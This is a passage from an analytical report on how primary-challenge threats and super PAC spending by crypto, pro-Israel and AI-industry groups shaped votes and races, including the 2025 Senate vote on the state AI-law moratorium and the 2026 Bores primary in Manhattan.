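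The case that made Fairshake's reputation is even weaker. Porter, a Democratic House member from California and a critic of the crypto industry, ran for an open Senate seat in 2024. Fairshake spent about $10 million attacking her, partly with claims that she had mistreated her staff. She finished third in the March primary and left Congress in January 2025. An unnamed political operative called the defeat "a masterpiece" in The New Yorker, saying it let the industry warn all its other critics.

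But Porter was not an incumbent senator, and she was also competing with Republicans on California's all-party ballot. She got about 15 percent of the vote, and the Republican Steve Garvey took second place with nearly 32 percent. Adam Schiff, the leading Democrat, had far more money than Porter and spent some of it on advertisements that presented Garvey as his main rival, which helped Garvey with Republicans. To explain the gap between Porter and Garvey, Fairshake's attacks would have had to lose her more than half of the votes she could otherwise have won. A group that wants a reputation for ending careers benefits from attacking candidates who are already losing.

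The United Democracy Project has failed too. In 2024 it spent about $4.6 million against Dave Min, who was running for the House seat Porter had given up, and Min won. In February 2026 it attacked Tom Malinowski, a former congressman from New Jersey who was open to conditions on military aid to Israel. He narrowly lost the primary to Analilia Mejia, who was much more critical of Israel.

AIPAC's reputation also hasn't kept Democrats from changing their minds about Israel. In November 2024, five months after Bowman's defeat, no more than 19 senators voted for any of three resolutions to block arms sales to Israel. In July 2025, 27 voted to block arms sales, more than half of the Democrats. The war in Gaza had changed what Democratic voters wanted, and senators who feared a primary had more reason to vote against AIPAC's position. Money seems to have the most influence on subjects that primary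 voters don't think about, such as crypto and, so far, the details of AI law.

### Did votes on crypto change?

Congress passed its first major crypto law, the GENIUS Act, in July 2025. It set rules for stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The Senate had approved it in June by 68 to 30, with 18 Democrats in favor. The House also passed the CLARITY Act, which would divide oversight of other crypto assets between two federal agencies. The House had passed a similar bill in May 2024, so Democrats' votes can be compared before and after Fairshake's general-election spending that fall.

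| House vote | Democrats for | Democrats against | Share for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight of crypto markets, May 2024 | 71 | 133 | 35 percent |
| Oversight of crypto markets, July 2025 | 78 | 134 | 37 percent |
| Stablecoins, July 2025 | 102 | 110 | 48 percent |

In between, Fairshake had spent about $40 million to help defeat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and had held up crypto bills. House Democrats' support for the market bill rose by only two percentage points, and it should have risen more if his defeat had frightened many of them. Some of that rise must also have come from new members, some of whom Fairshake had helped elect.

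The comparison can't rule out an earlier effect, because Porter lost two months before the first vote. But some Democrats already supported the industry before her loss, including six on the House Financial Services Committee who voted for the first version of the market bill in July 2023. The comparison could also miss an effect in 2025. President Trump's family had gone into the crypto business, which gave Democrats a new reason to vote no, and fear of Fairshake may have kept some of them from doing so.

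The Senate's votes on the stablecoin bill look more like ordinary bargaining. On May 8, 2025, Democrats, including several who had supported the bill in committee, blocked it because they wanted stronger rules on money laundering and foreign issuers. Eleven days later, after negotiators changed the text, 16 Democrats voted to move it forward. Senators terrified of the industry would hardly have blocked its favorite bill in public. They also had reasons besides fear to vote yes, since even many critics of crypto thought stablecoins needed some federal rules.

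The best evidence of influence may lie outside roll-call votes. Brown's defeat removed the committee chairman most likely to keep crypto bills from reaching the floor, though he would have lost the chairmanship even if he had won reelection, because Republicans won the Senate. As with Cantor and immigration, control of the agenda probably mattered more than any change in how members voted.

### Fairshake's money in 2026

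This kind of money faced little competition in House primaries because the parties' own super PACs mostly save theirs for November. By late May 2026, eight of the 12 biggest outside spenders in House primaries had ties to crypto, AI or pro-Israel donors, according to Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers*. Protect Progress spent the most, $15.8 million in nearly a dozen Democratic primaries. It used almost $5 million of that to try to replace Al Green, a veteran Texas Democrat, with Christian Menefee, a freshman.

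The targets tried to make the money an issue, with mixed results. Daniel Biss won an Illinois primary after campaigning against AIPAC's involvement, although an AIPAC-aligned group had spent $9.8 million supporting two other candidates in the state, one of them his opponent. Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, told Axios that candidates like to believe such attacks move voters but that few people care. Jared Huffman, a California Democrat, thought AIPAC had overplayed its hand and would need a long time to recover its credibility.

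A Democratic wave worked against the crypto industry's spending in the November midterms. Crypto super PACs spent more than $170 million of their roughly $260 million, Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*. About $40 million went to Ohio, where Brown ran for the Senate again and this time won.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted the competitive races in which crypto or AI super PACs took a side. Of the 12 with results by the morning after the election, their side lost nine. They spent $74.7 million on the losers and $28.3 million on the winners. They were undefeated in safe seats, but White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, points out that their candidates there were always going to win. That is also a reason to discount the 2024 figure that 85 percent of the candidates Fairshake supported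 won their primaries.

A national swing is hard to overcome with money in a general election, so these losses don't show that Fairshake's threat in primaries was empty. But Brown, its most prominent victim, is now on his way back to the Senate, and legislators who were impressed by his defeat in 2024 have some reason to fear Fairshake less. The crypto committees still have tens of millions of dollars, though, and Leading the Future, which AI investors founded in 2025, has copied their method.

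### The map that Indiana's senators rejected

States normally redraw their congressional districts once a decade, after the census. In 2025 Trump asked Republican states to do it early so that the party could keep its majority in the U.S. House. Indiana's proposed map was meant to give Republicans all nine of the state's seats, two more than they had. Trump, Vice President JD Vance and Governor Mike Braun lobbied state legislators for months, and Trump threatened to support primary challengers against Republicans who refused. The state House passed the map, but on December 11 the state Senate rejected it by 31 to 19, with 21 Republicans joining all ten Democrats.

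The threat may have moved some of the 19 who voted yes, but it failed to win the vote. Timing was probably part of the reason. Only eight of the 21 who voted no were running in 2026, and two more were retiring, so about half had no primary until 2028. But the eight who were running voted no even though they would face voters soon. Travis Holdman, one of the Senate's senior Republicans, said he had done what his constituents asked. Some senators also received bomb threats and false emergency calls that sent police to their homes, which may have hardened opinions.

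Trump then endorsed a challenger to each of the eight. National groups spent more than $10 million against them, and the Senate Republicans' campaign committee spent about $3 million defending them, according to Indiana Capital Chronicle's *Redistricting return, leadership questions loom after Indiana Senate primary shakeup*. More than $2 million of the spending against them came from the Club for Growth. Groups linked to Braun and US Senator Jim Banks spent $1.3 million on attack advertisements against Holdman, according to The Daily Beast's *Bitter GOP Split Erupts After Trump-Backed Candidates Sweep Elections* (2026), and he lost by more than 20 points.

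Six of the eight incumbent senators Trump targeted lost in the May primary, though early reports counted only five defeats. One of the other two won clearly. The other, Spencer Deery, won by 6,335 votes to 6,332 after the state's highest court overruled a recount commission that had declared his opponent the winner, Indiana Capital Chronicle reported.

It's impossible to separate the effect of Trump's endorsement from that of the money. The subject of the vote also helped the challengers. Blake Fiechter, who beat Holdman, said that voters often brought up redistricting, especially after Virginia approved a map that favored Democrats. A Republican challenger could tell primary voters that the incumbent had helped the other party win the House, which is a much easier case to make than one about a safety audit.

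### What the surviving senators did

The survivors didn't immediately give in. The day after the primary, Jean Leising, who had voted no, said she expected many of the others to vote no again. "Why would we change our mind now?" she asked. Rodric Bray, who led the Senate and had also voted no, planned to run for another term as leader, and some colleagues thought he had the votes.

Bray withdrew on July 31. His formal statement mentioned neither Trump nor the map (ABC News, *Republican Indiana Senate leader who defied Trump on redistricting leaving post*, 2026). But Bonilla Muñiz (*Garten announces Indiana Senate leadership bid*, 2026) reported that Bray had cited promises to recruit and fund primary challengers against any senator who supported him, and that he didn't want to put members at risk. On August 18 the Republican senators unanimously backed Chris Garten, who had supported the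 map, to replace him. In November, Garten removed three committee chairs who had supported Bray (Inside INdiana Business, *Bevy of new Senate committee chairs named*, 2026).

This is the clearest case so far of a primary threat that worked without a primary. The 2025 threat failed, but six defeats made the next one believable. The new demand was also easier to meet, because a senator who had voted no on the map could accept a new leader without publicly reversing a position. The leader appoints committee chairs, chooses which committee gets each bill and largely sets the Senate's agenda, so the change may affect many bills unrelated to maps.

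The map has not come back to a vote. It needs 26 votes to pass, and the primaries seemed to bring it close. In August, Braun said that redistricting would be up to the legislature and listed property taxes and utility costs among his own priorities (Indiana Capital Chronicle, *Braun joins Trump in hailing Senate leadership change*, 2026). In November, Democrats increased their Senate seats by half (Focal News, *Indiana Senate Democrats, Republicans Name Leadership and Committee Chairs for 2027 Session*, 2026), which may have put 26 votes out of reach again. They also won at least 16 Republican seats in the state House. McCoy's *What voters want after Democrats' big gains in Indiana* (2026) attributes those gains partly to anger at Trump.

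The rejected map might even have hurt Republicans. To win all nine districts, its designers had to spread Republican voters thinly, which is risky in a bad year for the party. *GOP Kicked Out Indiana Republicans Who Saved Them from Further Embarrassment* (Griffiths, 2026) cites calculations by Nick Roberts, an Indianapolis city councilor, in which one statewide Democratic candidate, Beau Bayh, carried all nine proposed districts. Bayh comes from a famous political family and probably ran ahead of his party, so Democrats wouldn't necessarily have won all nine congressional races. Still, the senators who lost their seats may have saved some Republican seats in Congress.

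### Bill Cassidy and Thomas Massie

In May 2026, two Republican members of Congress lost primaries to Trump-endorsed challengers within four days of each other. One was Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, who had voted to convict Trump in his 2021 impeachment trial. Cassidy, a doctor, had strong doubts about Robert F. Kennedy Jr., Trump's choice for health secretary, but voted to confirm him in 2025. He came third in the May 16 primary, behind Representative Julia Letlow, whom Trump had recruited, and the state treasurer, John Fleming.

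A rule change helped defeat him. Louisiana used to let every voter choose among all the candidates for Senate, but in 2026 Democrats couldn't vote in the Republican primary. Brookings' *So far, Trump’s political revenge campaigns have been successful* (2026) argues that closed primaries favor Trump's candidates because his supporters turn out reliably.

Cassidy gained nothing by voting for Kennedy. If the president never forgives an old vote, giving in later barely lowers a legislator's chance of defeat, so he may as well vote as he likes. A group that wants votes has to be willing to leave legislators alone once they switch, and other legislators have to see it do so.

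Representative Massie of Kentucky said he voted with his party about 90 percent of the time, but he voted against Trump's main tax and spending law in July 2025, pushed to release the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and supported resolutions to end US fighting with Iran. He lost on May 19 to Ed Gallrein, a farmer and former Navy SEAL, in the most expensive House primary ever. Trump recruited and endorsed Gallrein, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth campaigned for him. Pro-Israel groups spent nearly $8 million to remove Massie, who opposed aid to Israel. Because Trump and these groups opposed Massie at the same time, his defeat doesn't show whether either alone would have been enough to beat him.

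An incumbent who loses a primary in May stays in office until January and no longer has to fear a primary challenge. Three days after his defeat, Cassidy voted for the first time to limit Trump's war powers in Iran, and the resolution passed with four Republican votes. In late July, according to ABC News, John Cornyn, who had lost his runoff in Texas, was blocking Todd Blanche, Trump's nominee for attorney general. Trump may think the lesson to other Republicans is worth a few lost votes. Brookings also warned that nominees who win with his support could struggle in November. Democrats took the Senate, but they gained almost everywhere, so the result alone doesn't prove the warning right.

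### A Republican who faces two threats

Activists who threaten Republicans with a primary challenge for voting against AI oversight are in a difficult position if Trump opposes the bill, because he may endorse challengers to Republicans who vote for it. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and he has urged Congress to override them.

The Indiana results allow a rough calculation. Targeted senators lost 75 percent of the time, compared with 3.6 percent for state legislators in general. If a Republican thinks there is one chance in ten that Trump will endorse a challenger over an AI vote, then voting for oversight adds

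0.10 × (75 − 3.6) ≈ 7 percentage points

to the chance of losing the nomination. Activists would have to add more than that on the other side, which is about twice the average legislator's total risk from every cause. If the chance of Trump getting involved is one in fifty, the figure falls to about 1.4 points, and a well-organized local group might match it.

Eight races in one state are weak evidence for these numbers. The 75 percent is probably too high for AI, because Trump had campaigned for the Indiana map for months, national groups had paid for the challengers, and the vote was about which party would control Congress. Still, the calculation shows that the Republican's main question is whether Trump will care about this particular vote. Activists can influence that by choosing bills he hasn't mentioned, or by working in state legislatures, where he is less likely to notice. They could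 also try to win him over, which would put the stronger threat on their side.

Favorable polls protect legislators less than they seem to. Even if most Republican primary voters want AI rules, a challenger can campaign on loyalty to Trump and never mention AI, just as Fairshake's ads don't mention crypto. Holdman thought his constituents agreed with him about the map. Activists would have to make a legislator's vote on AI matter to primary voters as much as Trump's endorsement does, which is hard to do with a new issue.

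Activists have a timing advantage with some legislators. A senator who won a six-year term in 2026 won't face another primary until 2032, more than three years after Trump is due to leave office. An AI group could promise help or opposition in that primary, but that promise is hard to believe from an organization that may not exist by then.

Democrats don't have to fear Trump endorsing a primary challenger, so in their primaries activists would compete mainly with donors. Democrats also have enough senators to block most preemption bills if they stay united. Passing a federal oversight law is harder, because it needs Republican votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. A campaign that threatened only Democrats could therefore protect state laws for a while, but it might lead Republican state legislators to see AI oversight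 as a Democratic cause.

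## The Senate's 99–1 vote on state AI laws

Before dawn on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from the Republicans' main budget bill. Republican leaders in both chambers and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had supported the ban. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who hosts the *War Room* podcast, had spent the previous day urging listeners to call their senators. He compared the result to the battles that opened the American Revolution. If his account is right, fear of Republican activists has already influenced the Senate on AI once.

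### How the ban got into the budget bill

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, proposed the ban on state AI laws in 2024 so that companies wouldn't face 50 sets of rules while Congress worked on one. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, raised the idea at a hearing in May 2025, and House Republicans put a ten-year version into the budget bill. The House passed the bill by one vote. Two weeks later Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, admitted that she hadn't known about the ban and would have voted against the bill if she had, according to Nguyen's report for The Verge, *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*.

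The budget bill was the best chance to enact preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Congress can pass budget bills through reconciliation, which requires only a simple majority in the Senate, so 41 opponents couldn't block the bill. But Senate rules keep matters unrelated to the budget out of these bills, so Cruz tied the ban to money. Under the final version, states that wanted part of a new $500 million fund would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws for five years. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, said the wording also put the existing $42.5 billion broadband program at risk, which Cruz denied.

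Opponents needed a majority to pass an amendment removing the ban. Democrats held 47 seats, so the amendment needed at least four Republican votes. According to Privacy Daily's *Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal* (2025), three Republicans opposed the House's version by June 12: Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that Hawley promised on Bannon's podcast on June 24 to get the ban out of the bill.

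State officials also objected, many because they had just passed their own AI laws. Blackburn's *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children* cites opposition from 17 Republican governors and 37 state attorneys general. The Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, also opposed the ban, as did parents whose children had died after being harmed online.

### The deal that lasted a day

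On Sunday, June 29, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise. It cut the ban from ten years to five and was supposed to exempt laws that protect children online or stop AI from imitating artists. Blackburn also hoped that Cruz would advance her Kids Online Safety Act, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*

That night LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis arguing that the text might not do what Blackburn wanted. The exemption covered only laws that placed no "disproportionate burden" on AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warned that the exemption might not protect even the ELVIS Act, Tennessee's law against AI copies of singers' voices. The group's objection appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*.

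On Monday morning Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer with close ties to Trump's circle, persuaded Bannon to give him the first hour of the show to attack the deal, which they called "AI amnesty." Around 6 p.m. Bannon announced that Blackburn was withdrawing, and about 8 p.m. she confirmed it. An hour later she filed an amendment to remove the ban, with Cantwell as cosponsor. The Senate voted on it shortly after 4 a.m. on Tuesday, during a record session of at least 45 votes.

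### Why Blackburn reversed herself

Bannon says he called Blackburn on Monday and told her that "our audience loves you and we have your back." He knew her decision two hours before the public did, so the two had evidently talked. Her spokesperson disputed that he had persuaded her. Each side had an interest in its version, because Bannon's influence depends on his reputation for moving senators, and a senator doesn't want to seem to take orders from a podcaster.

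Blackburn also had reasons unrelated to Bannon. She had opposed the ban for weeks and accepted the compromise only because she thought it exempted the laws she cared about. On the Senate floor, she said she still saw problems with the language and wanted to protect governors, state legislators and attorneys general (Communications Daily, *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline*, 2025). Transformer gives LawAI and the advocacy groups much of the credit, alongside Bannon and Davis. Their efforts overlapped within about 24 hours, so their effects can't be separated by timing.

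She did have a primary to think about, as five weeks later she announced that she was running for governor of Tennessee, where the Republican primary usually decides the winner. Many of Bannon's listeners could vote in it, and so could people in Nashville's music business. But Bannon says he offered her support, much as the Sunrise Movement had supported Ed Markey, and didn't threaten her.

Davis told The Verge that 3,000 people made 9,000 contacts with their senators. Spread evenly, that is 60 people per state and 90 contacts per senator. The Tea Party averaged about 400 registered activists per congressional district, while 3,000 people come to about seven. The calls were probably concentrated on Republicans, and staff may have taken them as a sign of how a much larger audience felt, but 60 callers can't decide a statewide primary by themselves.

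### The other 51 Republicans

With Blackburn, Hawley and Paul on the Democrats' side, the Senate was split 50 to 50. Susan Collins of Maine then signed on, and the Congressional Record (2025) lists Lisa Murkowski of Alaska as a cosponsor the same day. Collins was up for reelection in 2026, but Trump had lost her state three times, so the general election was a greater danger to her than the primary. Murkowski had won in 2010 without her party's nomination. Hawley and Paul had opposed the ban for weeks, and neither would face a primary before 2028. Of the five Republicans who gave the ban's opponents a majority, Blackburn had the most obvious reason to care about conservative primary voters.

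Blackburn may not have been essential. The 47 Democrats plus Hawley, Paul, Collins and Murkowski make 51, though Collins and Murkowski might not have joined an amendment that only Democrats were leading. Cruz said on the floor that his deal "would have passed easily" if she hadn't backed out.

The remaining 47 Republicans already knew the result when they voted. According to Brodkin (2025), in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*, Cruz had acknowledged that many colleagues would rather not vote on the question, and he then voted against his own provision. A senator loses almost nothing by giving up a lost cause, so *c* in the first section's inequality is close to zero. Even a slight fear of a future attack ad about "AI amnesty" would then be enough to switch a vote. A senator with no such fear might also switch to avoid defending a provision that its sponsor had abandoned.

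The threat of a primary challenge that people talked about that weekend came from Trump. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, had opposed the budget bill's Medicaid cuts, and Trump had said he would look for someone to run against him. On Sunday Tillis announced his retirement. The next day Thierer told Nguyen that many Republicans "live in fear of being primaried" for opposing Trump's priorities.

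That fear would have helped Cruz if Trump had backed the ban in public. Nguyen reports that Trump had privately approved the compromise and that lobbyists expected a statement at 1 a.m., but none came. Davis told the Associated Press that he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral despite pressure from Sacks, Cruz and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Nobody outside the White House can say how much the texts mattered. Trump wanted the budget bill on his desk by July 4, and a fight over one provision could have delayed it.

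Tillis cast the only vote to keep the ban. He had said that retiring gave him "pure freedom," the Daily Caller News Foundation reported, but his vote is weak evidence that the other senators were afraid to vote as they liked. Mitch McConnell was also retiring, and he voted to remove the ban. Others at the time thought Tillis was voting against every amendment on principle, in which case his vote had nothing to do with AI.

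Fear of primary voters may help explain why the vote was 99 to 1 rather than something like 52 to 48, but it probably explains little of why the ban lost. Transformer considered the result more a victory for groups opposed to big technology companies than for AI safety. It thought the Senate would probably have passed a ban that blocked only state laws about extreme risks, such as SB 1047, the California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

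### The defense bill and the executive order

In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered putting preemption into the annual defense bill. This time Trump supported it publicly, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Republican governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas attacked the plan. Nine Republicans and seven Democrats in the 31-member Texas Senate signed a letter to Cruz and John Cornyn about it. By December 2, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise had said supporters were looking for other places to pass it, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* (Belanger, 2025).

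*AI regulation delays plague Congress* (Everett, 2025) attributes the failure to divisions among Republicans. Trump's endorsement therefore didn't settle the question even within his own party. But Democrats also had leverage, because the defense bill would have needed 60 votes in the Senate. Since the plan never reached a roll call, no Republican had to vote against Trump on the record.

On December 11 Trump signed an executive order instead. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considers onerous. A president can't cancel state laws by order, so the task force has to win in court.

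Republicans who had resisted Congress's bans were much quieter about the order. A day later, Power 107's *GOP lawmakers silent on Trump's EO punishing state AI guardrails* reported that no Republican in Congress who had urged caution about AI had condemned it. Blackburn wrote that Trump was right about the need for federal standards, which was consistent with her position in July that states should be free to act until Congress passed its own protections for children. According to Raw Story, Bannon attacked the order but directed his criticism at the "tech bros," whom he accused of enriching themselves while trying to turn Trump's base away from the president. The contrast with July suggests that Republicans will oppose preemption more readily when they don't have to oppose the president, although the order, unlike a bill, gave them nothing to vote on.

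Some organizers knew how to turn this opposition into a primary threat. Brendan Steinhauser, who directed campaigns at FreedomWorks during the Tea Party years, now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that advocates safeguards on advanced AI. In The Verge's *Both sides of the aisle hate the AI moratorium* (2025), he estimated that the industry was on pace to spend $250 million to $300 million on influence. He said Republicans would follow that money until they saw many more ordinary people calling and coming to town halls. He warned Republicans about the midterms but didn't name anyone he would try to defeat.

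Nobody on the activists' side seems to have publicly threatened a member of Congress with a primary challenge over preemption in either 2025 fight. Bannon and Davis asked listeners to call, and the governors wrote letters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Bannon, Steinhauser and the former Tea Party Express chair Amy Kremer joined more than 60 Trump allies in a letter asking Trump to have the most powerful AI models tested and approved before release. Appealing to the president makes sense if his threat is stronger than theirs. Joe Allen, a regular on Bannon's show, later tried to build a more permanent conservative opposition to AI.

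### Preemption in December 2026

Congress still hasn't passed a preemption law. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement arguing that existing federal rules override state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

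Colorado had already weakened its law by then. In May, while xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department were both suing, the state replaced its 2024 act with one that relies mainly on notices to consumers. Colorado legislators had found the original hard to put into practice, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive. But a lawsuit can push a state to weaken its law without a vote in Congress, and primary threats against members of Congress can do little to prevent that.

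Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a three-year preemption in the House in June. Leading members of both parties criticized the draft. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would bar states from putting new obligations on AI developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main elements of AI oversight. The bill would leave alone state laws that protect minors, along with general laws and rules for businesses that use AI.

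The exemptions cover much of what prompted people to call Congress in 2025. Parents, and governors defending child-safety laws, would have less reason to fight this bill than Cruz's, so its opponents would mostly be people who care about oversight of developers. The FRONTIER Act is therefore close to a test of Transformer's bet that a narrower ban would pass.

On November 19, about two weeks after Democrats won the House, Trahan called for "floor preemption," under which state laws stricter than the federal one would survive. Her party will control the House in January, so it no longer needs to concede as much to Republicans to pass a bill there. The general election improved the prospects of state AI laws more than any primary had. However, "floor preemption" doesn't specify who decides whether a state law is stricter, and courts could read the term narrowly.

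Democrats will also control the Senate, though without the 60 votes needed for a federal standard. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state rules to keep differing but thinks a federal standard is possible. If Congress votes in 2027, the next primaries will be months away for House members and years away for most senators.

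## Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

Some of the AI industry's investors made a primary threat in 2025, which the activists who fought preemption that year don't seem to have done. In November, the investors' super PAC network, Leading the Future, announced that it would try to keep Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law, out of the US House. Seven months later he lost the Democratic primary in Manhattan. He was running for the seat of Representative Jerry Nadler, who was retiring, so the campaign didn't unseat an incumbent. A threat like this would worry only legislators who want higher office.

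### The law that made Bores a target

Bores is a computer engineer who worked from 2014 to 2019 at Palantir, a data-analysis company with large government contracts. He says he quit over the company's work on immigration enforcement. In the state Assembly, he sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, with state Senator Andrew Gounardes.

The act covers only the largest AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*. Each must publish an annual framework explaining how it assesses and reduces the risks of its models, and must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours of learning of them. The risks covered are catastrophes that could injure more than 50 people, such as an AI system engineering a new virus (Newsday, 2026). The state attorney general can sue companies that don't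 file reports or that make false statements. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will publish its own assessments of the developers, writes Whitney Curry Wimbish in The American Prospect.

Both chambers passed the bill easily, and 84 percent of New Yorkers supported it in a June 2025 poll. Bores and Gounardes originally wanted fines of $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul pressed for smaller penalties and weaker reporting rules, closer to those in California's law, and the fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. She signed the bill in December 2025, eight days after President Trump's order against state AI laws.

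### Leading the Future and Public First

Fortune (2025) reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Other donors include Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, investor Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity. Brockman and his wife gave as individuals, though journalists often call the network OpenAI-linked.

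The political strategists Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto run it. They copied Fairshake's structure, with one super PAC for Democratic races (Think Big) and another for Republican ones (American Mission), and their network shares a strategist with Fairshake's, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, doesn't have to name its donors. The Campaign Legal Center (2026) complained in May that Think Big and American Mission were also hiding whom they paid, by sending nearly all their payments through shell companies.

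Leading the Future wants a single national framework for AI and opposes state laws that it thinks would slow American companies and help China. The group said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), but Citation Needed found that its three super PACs had reported raising $75.8 million by the summer of 2026. Pledges and money given to the nonprofit may account for the difference.

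Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, lead Public First, a network they set up to counter Leading the Future. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports the network's Democratic candidates, and Defending Our Values supports its Republican ones. Much of the money comes through a nonprofit, Public First Action, which does not disclose its donors. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving the nonprofit $20 million.

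Carson told the Associated Press that he had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic's gift. A spokesman told CNBC that the gift could pay only for educating the public about AI policy. The restriction probably matters little, because Anthropic's money can pay for that education and free up other donors' money for elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to one of the network's super PACs (Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026)).

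Public First opposes federal attempts to block state AI laws unless Congress replaces them with adequate safeguards. Carson accepts that a comprehensive federal law could preempt state ones, and Leading the Future says it supports regulation, including the final version of the RAISE Act. The two groups disagree mainly over what states may do until Congress acts and how strict the eventual federal law should be.

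### From first target to second place

The 12th district runs across Manhattan from 14th Street to the top of Central Park. It is one of the richest districts in the country and a safe Democratic seat. Bores entered the race in October 2025. On November 17, before Hochul had signed the RAISE Act, Leading the Future named him its first target. Moffatt and Vlasto called the act an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws," according to Newsio (2025). Bores answered that if they were afraid of being regulated by people who understood their business, "they are telling on themselves" (Common Dreams).

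Bores's main rivals were Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly and a former aide to both Nadler and Michael Bloomberg; Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy; and George Conway, a former Republican known for attacking Trump. City & State (2026) reported that Think Big began its attack ads in January, five months before the vote, and that Bores's campaign sent a cease-and-desist letter over them. Fairshake's ads usually avoid crypto, but Think Big addressed AI policy directly in an early ad, arguing that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules.

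Public First's Democratic arm entered the race in February with $450,000, after Think Big had spent $1.1 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). A Leading the Future spokesperson later said that Anthropic and its allies had started the spending war, but the order of spending suggests the opposite.

Over the spring, Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, put about $3.5 million into his own super PAC supporting Bores. He said he was responding to "OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates" who wanted regulation. Unions and progressive groups then set up the Guardrails Alliance, partly because they thought Anthropic was a poor messenger. Adam Green, one of its organizers, told Wimbish that Anthropic didn't have "clean hands" to warn voters about big AI companies. Bores's opponents made a similar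 point, and Schlossberg told him he was in the middle of a "civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic."

Lasher won on June 23 with 39 percent of the vote. Bores got 35 percent, Schlossberg 11, Nina Schwalbe 7 and Conway 6, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan*.

### What each side spent

Published totals for the race range from $15 million to more than $40 million because reporters counted different groups on different days. The figures below for the two main AI super PACs come from Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) and *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which add up federal filings through December 1. The other figures come from the groups' own filings or from press reports, and some are incomplete.

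| Super PAC | Main source of money | Position | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Leading the Future | Against Bores | $8.2 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Public First Action | For Bores | $15.0 million |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen | For Bores | About $3.5 million |
| Dream NYC | Donors including an Anthropic employee | For Bores | At least $1.1 million |
| Guardrails Alliance | Unions and progressive groups | For Bores | About $0.3 million |
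| Stand for New York | Michael Bloomberg | For Lasher | About $10 million |
| Nuestro PAC | Hispanic political committees | Against Lasher | More than $3 million |

The rows add up to about $41 million, which fits the total of more than $40 million in *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* (Gioino, 2026). The $23 million in WYSU (2026) matches the first two rows. The $13 million for Bores in NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* covers only Public First, before its last filings. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him. The second through fifth rows come to $19.9 million, slightly more than that article's figure for Bores.

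Reports from before the election also leave out a late surge in spending. By June 9, Think Big had spent $6.5 million and Jobs and Democracy PAC $3.9 million, according to each group's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026). Jobs and Democracy PAC, Public First's arm, therefore spent about $11 million, nearly three quarters of its total, in the last two weeks.

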